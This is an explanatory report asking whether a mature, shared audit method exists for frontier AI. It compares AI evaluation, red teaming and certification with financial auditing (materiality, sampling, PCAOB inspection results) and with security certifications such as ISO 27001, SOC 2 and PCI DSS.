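# Is There a Mature, Shared Method for Auditing the Risks of Advanced AI?

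## What is an audit, and what makes an audit method mature?

In early December 2026, six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised the White House that each would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors also have no agreed rulebook, so they will have to decide, by themselves or with the companies that pay them, what to examine, how to examine it and what counts as a failure.

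An audit is an examination in which an independent party compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants, aviation authorities, food inspectors and product-testing laboratories have done such work for decades, but the practice is young for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a rigorous version in which outside experts with deep access to a developer's non-public information verify its safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. It concludes that, as of December 2025, auditing in this sense "does not yet exist", though a growing number of organisations test models and review documents in ways that could develop into it. Several of the paper's authors work for such organisations and want the field to expand.

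### One claim, several kinds of check

Writers on AI safety often use the words audit, evaluation, red teaming, impact assessment and assurance interchangeably. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey from the American digital-rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, blames this loose vocabulary for mismatched expectations. The differences are easiest to see by applying each term to the same claim. Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

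An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might put several hundred questions about laboratory technique to the model and count the correct answers. Or they might set a harmless laboratory task to volunteers with no training in biology, give half of them the model, and compare the two halves. Either way they end with a measurement, and a score of 60 per cent does not make the company's claim true or false until someone has decided how much help is too much. The testers also have to choose a version of the model. The public version may refuse such questions, so a low score could reflect the refusals and reveal little about what the model knows. For this reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to versions with minimal safeguards as well. (They also use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or the organisation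 that runs it.)

Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Bogen points out that organisers use the term for two different exercises. Finding harms that nobody has foreseen requires a broad mix of testers who are free to try anything, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds requires specialists who follow a fixed protocol. For the pathogen claim, biologists and experienced model-breakers would try to get past the refusals and record how often they succeed. A team assembled to find unforeseen harms would probably tell the company little about the strength of that safeguard.

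An impact assessment examines how a model may affect people. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a fundamental rights impact assessment compares the harms a system is likely to cause with the rights in the EU's Charter. For the pathogen claim, assessors would ask who would suffer if it were false, how far an outbreak might spread, and what medical researchers would lose if the model refused too often. Even if they answered these questions well, they might not know whether the claim is true.

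An auditor first establishes what the terms in the claim mean, including who counts as a novice, what counts as help, and which pathogens are dangerous. These definitions should appear in a document such as the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The auditor then collects evidence by reading the logs of the company's evaluations, repeating some of the tests, interviewing the staff who approved the release, and confirming that the company released the version it tested. Finally, the auditor reports whether the evidence supports the claim. A company with excellent evaluation scores could still fail, for example because it ran the tests on an earlier model.

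Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim "verification". They want auditors to judge companies against outside standards too, because a company might claim only that it "thought about safety" before release, and an auditor could confirm this without anyone learning much.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. To certify the pathogen claim, a certifier would need a standard that set a limit on help to novices. Certifying that the company has an orderly process for assessing biological risk is much easier, but a hurried customer could mistake that certificate for proof of the pathogen claim. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may read a narrow finding as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited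 AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, but the warning does not depend on that interest.

Accreditation is a formal check, by a higher body, that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. The accrediting body would check whether the auditor employs anyone who understands microbiology, and whether the auditor's firm helped design the safeguards it is judging. It would not examine the model itself.

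The purpose of an audit is to provide assurance, which is the justified confidence that its conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves. Assurance comes in degrees. Readers should gain less of it if they learn that the auditor spent two days with the company's own summary than if they learn that the auditor reran the tests.

### How wide to look

Bogen sorts assessments by purpose more than by name. Some inform people about a system's risks, some evaluate whether safeguards are adequate, some communicate findings to outsiders, and some are meant to change a company's behaviour. An assessment's success depends heavily on how broad its question is, and Bogen distinguishes four levels of breadth.

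| Scope | What the assessors do | Applied to the pathogen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Search for possible harms without a fixed list | Ask virologists, police and hospital staff what could go wrong |
| Structured | Work through a set list of harms | Take biological weapons as one entry among many |
| Focused | Study one harm by several methods | Combine model tests, expert interviews and observation of novices |
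| Specific | Apply one defined metric or requirement | Compare the score on a fixed question set with a preset limit |

Narrow questions produce answers that people can compare and act on. Gender Shades measured how often commercial software misjudged a person's gender from a photograph, and broke down the error rates by gender and skin tone. The researchers credit this metric with prompting three major suppliers to shrink the gaps substantially. But assessors with a narrow question miss whatever its designers did not foresee, and a company can improve the number without fixing the underlying problem. An audit in the strict sense needs fairly narrow questions, because the auditor must have criteria to compare the evidence with. Somebody therefore has to do an open-ended search for harms first, or the criteria will omit the ones nobody looked for.

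### Three parties, one of them in the dark

Every audit involves three parties. The audited company makes a claim and holds most of the evidence, and the auditor examines that evidence. The third party is everyone who relies on the auditor's report without having seen the evidence. This includes customers who may build on the model, insurers pricing a policy, investors, regulators, and members of the public whom a pathogen could infect.

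These people cannot test the pathogen claim on their own. According to Brundage and colleagues, even most specialist evaluators can only put questions to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. They can infer little from a refusal about what the model could do without its safeguards, and nothing about a stronger model that the company uses only internally. Publishing everything would not be a good remedy, since some of the secrecy is justified. Developers already withhold their thinking on how an attacker might misuse a model to build biological weapons, because those details would help the attacker. Interpreting the raw records also takes expert judgment. And it would be wasteful for thousands of customers to repeat an investigation when one trusted examination could serve them all.

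The company can check, and usually does, but it also wants to launch the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and Bogen cites research in which companies often failed to act on bad results from their own tests. A careful developer also spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can publish the same reassuring sentence about pathogens, and a buyer can't tell which developer was careful.

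An auditor solves this problem only if it is more trustworthy than the company, which is in doubt when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Bogen compares two audits of recruitment software. HireVue, which sold automated assessments of video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report but made readers accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the account of the findings. The second company, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers who published their contract, audit protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant before they delivered any results, and pymetrics could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the apparent conflict of interest.

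Bogen rates both cases as moderately independent. Highly independent assessors accept no limits on what they investigate or how they describe it, but they often lack the access to internal documents and staff that comes with a contract. An auditor of the pathogen claim would need both that access and the freedom to publish bad news.

### Seven marks of a mature method

The following criteria for judging an audit method's maturity draw on the practices of established audit fields and on the gaps that researchers have found in AI assessment. No standards body has issued this list, and someone else might reasonably divide it into six criteria or nine.

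1. An agreed subject. Auditors have to agree on whether they are examining a model, the product around it or the whole company. A model could pass every test while the company left its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, exposed to a thief who could then strip out the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as if it settled the question for the whole.

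2. Written criteria. Without them the auditor can offer only an opinion, which the company is free to dismiss as a matter of taste. The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a formal audit can lack this footing. The largest online platforms must undergo yearly audits that end in a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". But the law has no concrete expectations for how a platform should address specific risks, and Bogen expects that to make the right repairs hard to bring about.

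3. Agreed ways of gathering evidence. Two competent people with the same criterion can reach opposite results if they measure differently. At the American lender Upstart, an outside monitor was examining whether the company could use a lending model that was just as accurate but put protected groups at less of a disadvantage. As Bogen recounts, monitor and company ended in deadlock over the method, because they disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty.

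4. A threshold for failure. Bogen advises evaluators to fix the range of acceptable results before they run a test. Afterwards everyone knows which line would let the product through. Assessors of hiring practices in the United States commonly divide one group's selection rate by another's and look for ratios below 0.8. If an employer hires 30 per cent of male applicants and 21 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, which calls for a closer look. A sharp line can still be an arbitrary one, and Bogen warns of the artificial confidence it creates. Financial auditors work with a related idea, materiality: the size above which an error could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts.

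5. A stated level of confidence. Readers need to know how hard the auditor looked. Financial auditors give "limited" assurance or, on stronger grounds, "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. At the lowest, auditors lean heavily on what the company tells them; at the highest, they could rule out significant deception, which the authors consider not yet feasible. When auditors leave their confidence unstated, the public tends to assume too much, a mismatch known in accounting as the expectations gap. The statement also needs conditions attached, since an update to the model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

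6. Qualified and supervised auditors. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Supervision matters because a company that dislikes a finding can look for a more lenient auditor next year. Someone other than the client has to be able to inspect the auditor's work and impose a penalty for negligence.

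7. A record of agreement and prediction. Different auditors who receive the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, a property called inter-rater reliability. Agreement alone proves little, because they may all be using the same bad checklist. Their findings should also predict trouble: the probability of a serious failure after an adverse report, P(failure | adverse), should be clearly higher than the probability after a clean one, P(failure | clean). This is hard to show. A company that repairs the fault an auditor found will have no failure, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm, and catastrophes are too rare to count. The record has to rest largely on smaller incidents, near misses, and faults that came to light after an auditor had missed them.

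A method can be mature without being shared. A developer could have an excellent private procedure for testing the pathogen claim, with strict thresholds and a good record, but outsiders could not compare its results with a competitor's. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators typically work under bespoke, confidential contracts, which creates the same obstacle for much of today's testing.

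A method can also be shared without being mature. Every developer might run the same public question set, and every auditor might accept it, even though the questions test textbook knowledge and a novice's real difficulty is handling samples in the lab. The results would be easy to compare but misleading. A shared test like this could even make matters worse, because careless developers would earn the same credential as careful ones and nobody would have much reason to pay for a better test.

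## How does a financial audit reach its conclusion, and how often does it fail?

Auditors of company accounts work from two sets of rules. The first, accounting standards, defines what correct accounts look like. American companies follow US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), and most other countries require or permit the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). If a manufacturer reports that its customers owe it $300 million, for example, the accounting standards determine when it can record a sale and how much it must deduct for customers who will probably never pay.

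Auditing standards set out how to check that figure. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 to supervise those auditors. The two sets of standards differ in detail but share the same basic reasoning. According to TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, American standard-setters based a newer risk-assessment rule on its international counterpart and left the core concepts of audit risk unchanged.

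Accounts and audits have separate rulebooks, so people can judge whether the accounts are right independently of whether the auditor did enough work to know. Regulators treat an audit as deficient if the auditor did too little work, even if the accounts are correct.

### From risk assessment to opinion

The auditor first works out where errors are likely by learning how the company makes money, who runs it, which computer systems produce the numbers and what went wrong in earlier audits. The audit manual of GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, points to accounts that depend on managers' judgement, such as allowances for loans that may go bad. The auditor also compares the new figures with expectations. If a lender made more loans this year but its loan balances fell, borrowers may have repaid early, or the books may be wrong.

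Next the auditor sets materiality, the size of error that would sway a reasonable reader of the accounts. Nobody can measure this directly, so auditors usually start from a percentage. The international standard on materiality, ISA 320, gives 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer and 1 per cent of revenue or spending for a non-profit organisation, and it allows higher or lower figures. For a manufacturer that earned $200 million before tax, the starting point would be $10 million. A fraud well below that amount may still be material because, as GAO reminds its auditors, readers usually take a deliberate misstatement more seriously than a clerical slip of the same size.

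Two errors of $6 million would each fall below a $10 million limit but together exceed it. Auditors therefore set a lower limit for individual accounts, here $7.5 million for the receivables. The PCAOB calls this tolerable misstatement.

Auditors get some of their evidence by calculation. In one of GAO's examples, a borrower with an average debt of $1 billion at 8 per cent should have paid about $80 million in interest, but the books show $95 million. Managers explain that they borrowed more and that rates rose. Under GAO's manual, the auditor should reject this explanation because it covers why interest was higher than expected, but not why it was $15 million higher. The managers then show that the average rate was 9 per cent, which adds $10 million, and that extra loans raised the average balance by $50 million, which adds $4.5 million. The auditor checks both points against the lenders'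 letters and statements, and does not pursue the remaining $0.5 million.

For other accounts, the auditor examines individual items, and where the search starts depends on what is being checked. To check whether recorded sales took place, the auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the invoice and delivery behind each one. To check whether the company left sales out, the auditor starts from the shipping log and looks for each delivery in the ledger, because a sample drawn from the ledger, however large, cannot include a missing entry.

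At the end, the auditor adds up the errors, asks the company to correct them, and gives one of four opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. The choice among the other three depends on what went wrong and how much of the accounts it affects.

| | Problem confined to part of the accounts | Problem that undermines the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
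| The auditor found a material error and the company did not correct it | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for this matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: fair except for possible errors in this area | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

A lender who has never met the auditor can look up what each of the four means.

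### Why 120 items can be enough

A company with $300 million in receivables may have tens of thousands of invoices, and no auditor reads them all. How many are enough depends on how much risk of a wrong opinion the auditor will accept. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Auditors commonly write it as a product:

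audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would occur if the company had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests also miss it. Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can lower detection risk by doing more work.

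Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent, assumes the worst about the account (inherent risk = 1) and has no evidence that the controls work (control risk = 1). Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (1 × 1) = 5 per cent.

Auditors often sample by value, which gives every dollar, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. If the auditor expects to find no errors, the sample size is the account's value times a confidence factor, divided by the tolerable misstatement. For a $300 million account with a confidence factor of 3.0 and a tolerable misstatement of $7.5 million, that is 300 × 3.0 / 7.5 = 120 items. The auditor picks a random starting point, selects one dollar in every $2.5 million, and examines the invoice that contains it. An invoice of $2.5 million or more is certain to be selected, while an invoice of $25,000 has a 1 in 100 chance.

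The factor of 3.0 comes from a short calculation. If $7.5 million of the $300 million is false, a randomly chosen dollar has a 2.5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that all n selected dollars are sound is therefore 0.975^n, or about e^(−0.025n), where e is about 2.718. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 0.05. e^(−x) equals 0.05 when x = ln 20 = 2.996, which auditors round to 3.0. So 0.025n must reach 3.0, which gives n = 120. The same factor underlies an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor who can tolerate a control failing 5 per cent of the time may accept the result after finding no failures in 60 items, and 60 × 0.05 = 3.0.

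If the auditor tests the company's controls and concludes that they would stop a material error about half the time, control risk falls to 0.5, and detection risk may rise to 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 10 per cent. Because ln 10 = 2.303, the factor drops to 2.3, and 300 × 2.3 / 7.5 = 92 items suffice. If calculations like the one about interest payments would also catch half of the material errors that got past the controls, the item-by-item tests may run a 20 per cent risk of missing one, and about 64 items are enough.

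These samples are large enough only if the auditor finds no errors in them. If one of the 120 invoices is overstated by half, it counts as an error of $1.25 million, half of the $2.5 million interval it represents. The auditor can then no longer be 95 per cent confident that the total error is below $7.5 million, and has to do more work or ask the company to investigate and correct the account.

The arithmetic is exact, but inputs such as a control risk of 0.5 are judgments rather than measurements, and the PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid that leaves some factors out. Multiplying the risks also makes sense only if they are independent, and fraud breaks that assumption. A manager who invents sales may be able to override the controls and forge the invoices too. All 120 documents would then look sound, and so would a sample of 1,200. The PCAOB calls the risk of such errors nonsampling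 risk. An auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement by choosing the wrong test or not recognising a false document.

### Checking the controls themselves

A control is any routine that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that the employee who approves a new supplier may not also pay it. Good controls reduce the testing an auditor has to do, so the profession needed a common description of them. Most American listed companies use a framework that COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations, published in 1992 and revised in 2013. The framework has five components: the control environment (roughly, whether senior managers take honesty and competence seriously), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

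In an ordinary audit, the auditor studies the company's controls only to plan the tests and gives no opinion on them. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls.

The finding that companies fear here is a material weakness, which is a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. The test is what could happen, so if one clerk at the manufacturer can create a customer, record large sales to it and write off the unpaid debt, the company may have a material weakness even if the clerk is honest and every figure is correct. Auditors of larger companies report on both the accounts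 and the process that produced them, and a company can pass on one and fail on the other.

### Rules written after scandals

The system took more than 150 years to build, and much of it was added after failures. The British Parliament first required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, dropped the rule in 1856 and restored it in 1900. After the crash of 1929, Congress required audited accounts from companies selling shares to the American public. Auditors still did not routinely observe stock counts or write to customers to confirm debts. That changed after 1938, when about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, turned out not to exist. The profession made both checks standard the following year. The sampling standard behind the 120 invoices dates from the early 1980s, and COSO grew out of a commission on fraudulent reporting that began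 work in 1985.

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, collapsed in December 2001 after years of clean opinions from Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. Enron had used partnerships to keep debts and losses off its books. Andersen noticed some of the errors and in 1997 proposed $51 million of corrections, which Enron declined to make. The corrections came to nearly half of that year's net profit of $105 million, but Andersen compared them with the larger profits of more normal years, judged them immaterial and signed off on the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After an even bigger bankruptcy at the telephone company WorldCom in 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended self-regulation for auditors of listed companies, created the PCAOB and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting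 to the companies they audit.

A similar failure came to light in Europe in June 2020, when the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. Ernst & Young (EY) had given the company clean opinions for a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask a bank in Singapore to confirm that it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

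Andersen found errors and explained them away, and EY omitted a basic check, so neither failure came from a gap in the audit method. Investigators could later judge both firms against a mature method, but having that method did not make either firm follow it.

After such collapses, people ask where the auditors were. Part of the answer is that the public expects a guarantee while auditors promise only reasonable assurance, a difference known as the expectations gap. GAO's model letter to clients describes reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, and warns that auditors are more likely to miss a material fraud than a material mistake, because fraud may involve forgery or collusion. American standards still require auditors to plan for material misstatements from either cause, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has criticised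 auditors for falling short. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns them not to concentrate on the risk of error and overlook signs of fraud. Explaining the limits of an audit can correct the public's belief in a guarantee, but it doesn't improve audits that fail to provide reasonable assurance.

### What inspectors find

Nobody knows how often auditors approve false accounts, because undetected fraud is not counted. The best regular measure comes from the PCAOB, whose inspectors review a selection of finished audits each year. They record a "Part I.A deficiency" when a firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. In 2025 they inspected 143 firms, examined parts of 780 audits, and found such deficiencies in 23 per cent of the audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Two years earlier the rate was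 46 per cent (PCAOB, 2025, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*).

| Kind of audit firm | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
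| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

The share of companies that published false accounts is probably far below 23 per cent. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. It adds that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risk areas, so their findings may not represent an audit firm's work as a whole. Both points are fair, but restatements give only a lower bound on the number of bad accounts. A company restates only after someone has found an error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence may have missed one.

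The quality of audits also varies among firms that follow the same rules. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* reports 2025 deficiency rates of 5 per cent for both Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. The next two firms in size, Grant Thornton and BDO, had rates of 33 and 34 per cent. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

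The recent improvement is also in dispute. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 20 per cent and then to 8 per cent. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, examines the last drop in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14 and 17 per cent. Kramer puts the probability that random variation explains the fall at 1 in 14,000, so the auditors' work, the inspectors' methods, or the regulator's willingness to publish bad findings must have changed.

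Kramer suspects the last of these. The four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date, and the delay might mean that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Rates for smaller American firms also fell steeply, which is evidence against simple favouritism towards the largest firms, although a general softening would explain both. The rate for non-US members of the global networks rose slightly, however, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators also found a small increase in 2025. The evidence does not show how much of the American improvement is real.

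The doubt arises partly because the PCAOB, which Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to imitate for AI, has itself been under attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and Ellis (2026) calls the regulator "defanged". Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and that its penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million. That year it completed 28 cases about audit work before its chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

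The regulator still operates, and in November 2026 it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). A new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). But Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair in February, already plans to revise it (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). He also wants inspectors to draw on audit firms' own assessments of which clients and accounts are risky. This could allow inspectors to cover more audits (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*), but it could also give the firms more influence over where inspectors look.

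## What do cybersecurity and data protection certificates verify?

When a company pays an outside supplier to run its payroll, it shares its employees' salary details, addresses and bank details. It usually can't inspect the supplier's computers, so it asks for a certificate or an audit report and relies on it much as a lender relies on audited accounts. Security is harder to audit than accounts, however. An accountant can find that a company overstated its receivables by $6 million, but a security auditor has no ledger showing how likely a thief is to get into the payroll database next year.

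Security standards address this problem in two ways. Some require a company to identify and manage its own risks systematically. Others require particular safeguards, such as a minimum password length.

### A certificate for managing risk

ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international security standard, leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to the company. It is a management system standard, meaning it covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, manages risk and corrects its mistakes. DNV's *In a cyber‑driven era, ISO/IEC 27001 is non‑negotiable* gives an undated count of 48,671 certified organisations.

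If the payroll supplier wants a certificate, it first chooses the scope, which may be the whole company or only the team that runs the payroll service. Its senior managers then approve a security policy and assign responsibilities. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* includes both duties in its clause list.

The supplier next assesses its risks. The standard does not prescribe a scoring method, but many companies rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two ratings. If the supplier rates the theft of an unencrypted laptop 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the risk scores 12. A company that has decided to accept no score above 8 must act, perhaps by encrypting its laptops. A company that accepts scores up to 12 may leave its laptops unencrypted if a responsible manager approves the remaining risk. Both companies can earn the certificate because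 the standard sets no maximum for acceptable risk, though an auditor may question a very lax limit.

The company then compares its chosen safeguards with Annex A, a list of 93 controls under four themes: organisational, people, physical and technological. The controls include background checks on new staff, locks on server rooms, and backups. The previous edition, from 2013, had 114 controls, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* lists 11 of the current controls as new. The certifier DQS describes Annex A as a list of possible controls that a company may add to.

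The company records its decisions in a Statement of Applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each Annex A control. The payroll supplier might exclude the control on outsourced software development because its own employees write all its code. A customer will learn more about what a certificate covers from this document than from the certificate, which usually shows little beyond the company's name, the scope and the dates.

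Certifiers audit in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether staff follow these documents. If the company has stated that managers review access rights every quarter, the auditor asks for the latest reviews and interviews someone who carried one out. The company must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs a plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years. An auditor returns each year for a shorter surveillance visit, and the company needs a full reassessment to renew.

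Anyone can issue a certificate, so customers also need a reason to trust the certifier. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The standard covers competence and impartiality, and bars a certifier from helping a client build the system it will later audit. ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for information security, including how much time auditors must spend at companies of different sizes. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's files and watches some of its auditors at work. This resembles the PCAOB's supervision of financial auditors, but accreditation bodies generally don't publish deficiency rates like the PCAOB's, so outsiders can't tell how often certifiers approve companies on too little evidence.

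A small company can afford ISO 27001 certification more easily than the kind of financial audit that listed companies undergo. The certifier Amtivo quotes about £3,675 to £4,425 for the initial certification of a small company with one site. Amtivo acknowledges that ISO 27001 cannot prevent breaches but expects certified companies to respond to them faster.

### An opinion on the company's controls

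American customers often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. Accounting firms produce these reports under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The four possible outcomes are the same as in a financial audit, from a clean opinion to a disclaimer.

SOC 2 audits use the AICPA's trust services criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The criteria are broad, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. One criterion requires, in essence, that the company let only authorised people into its systems. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* reports that Ernst & Young tested 92 controls at Amazon Web Services. A small payroll supplier would have far fewer,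 but its auditor could still give the same opinion.

There are two types of report. According to Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, a Type 1 report covers the company's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year.

Suppose the payroll supplier has a rule that it closes departing employees' accounts within 24 hours. For a Type 1 report dated 31 March, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report on the six months to 31 March, the auditor gets a list of everyone who left during that period, picks 25 of them and checks when the supplier closed each account. If it closed three of the 25 late, the report lists this as an exception. The auditor may still give a clean opinion if other controls made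 up for the delay, and the customer has to decide whether the three late closures matter.

SOC 2 reports also list controls that the supplier expects its customers to run, such as telling the supplier promptly when a payroll clerk resigns. The 2024 SOC Benchmark Study, published by Mondaq, found an average of 8.9 of these controls per report. A customer who doesn't read the report may not run them, which can leave security gaps.

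Schoenfeld reports that about 29 per cent of S&P 500 companies get SOC audits, which include a version for financial reporting as well as SOC 2. The audits are associated with an increase of about $900,000 a year, or 70 per cent, in audit-related fees. Schoenfeld treats this spending as a lower bound on what the audits are worth to the companies. But a company may value an audit because it wins customers, so the fees are not evidence that the audit prevents data theft.

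The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work, which the accounting profession oversees through its own peer review. This may matter more as the market for SOC 2 reports grows. According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*, accountants warned in the profession's journal in February 2026 that selling them in high volume could damage their quality and objectivity. Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the subject.

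### Looking for the weakness nobody listed

An auditor who compares controls with criteria can overlook a flaw that neither the company nor the standard's writers thought of. Penetration testing is meant to find such flaws. The company hires testers, agrees with them on which systems they may attack and for how long, and receives a report on how far they got.

The testers start by mapping what an outsider can see, then look for a way in, and then try to get further into the system. At the payroll supplier, they might find that the form for uploading a profile picture also accepts a small program. Running it gives them control of a web server that holds no salaries. On that server they find an old file containing a password, which an administrator has also used for the payroll database. The testers can show that these faults together expose everyone's bank details, whereas an auditor with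 a checklist might have rated each fault as minor or never opened the old file.

Breaking into a system is strong evidence that it has a weakness, but failing to break in is only weak evidence that it is safe. The financial auditor who tests 120 invoices can calculate the risk of missing a material error because the ledger defines what there is to sample. Security testers can't make the same calculation because nobody has a complete list of the ways into a computer system. If they find nothing in two weeks, the system may be sound, or it may have a weakness that more time or a more inventive tester would have revealed.

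Even so, customers accept these reports as proof of security. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small Danish companies that sell software to other businesses, several participants gave customers penetration test reports on request. Participants called the price of certification a major barrier, and one company had passed an ISO 27001 compliance check without getting the certificate. Some ran cheap automated tools that immediately produce a report showing security levels on a colour scale. These tools mostly look for patterns that their makers already know.

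### Rules with a fixed line

The payment card industry is more prescriptive. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set up a council that publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to everyone who handles card data. Its 12 main requirements break down into many specific rules. For instance, a shop may not keep a card's security code after authorising a payment. It must also fix any flaw visible from the internet that scores 4.0 or more on a common severity scale from 0 to 10.

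Payment card security checks are stricter for merchants that handle more transactions. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), merchants with more than six million card transactions a year need an on-site audit, while those with fewer than one million need only complete a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a remote scan every quarter. Most online shops fall into the smaller group.

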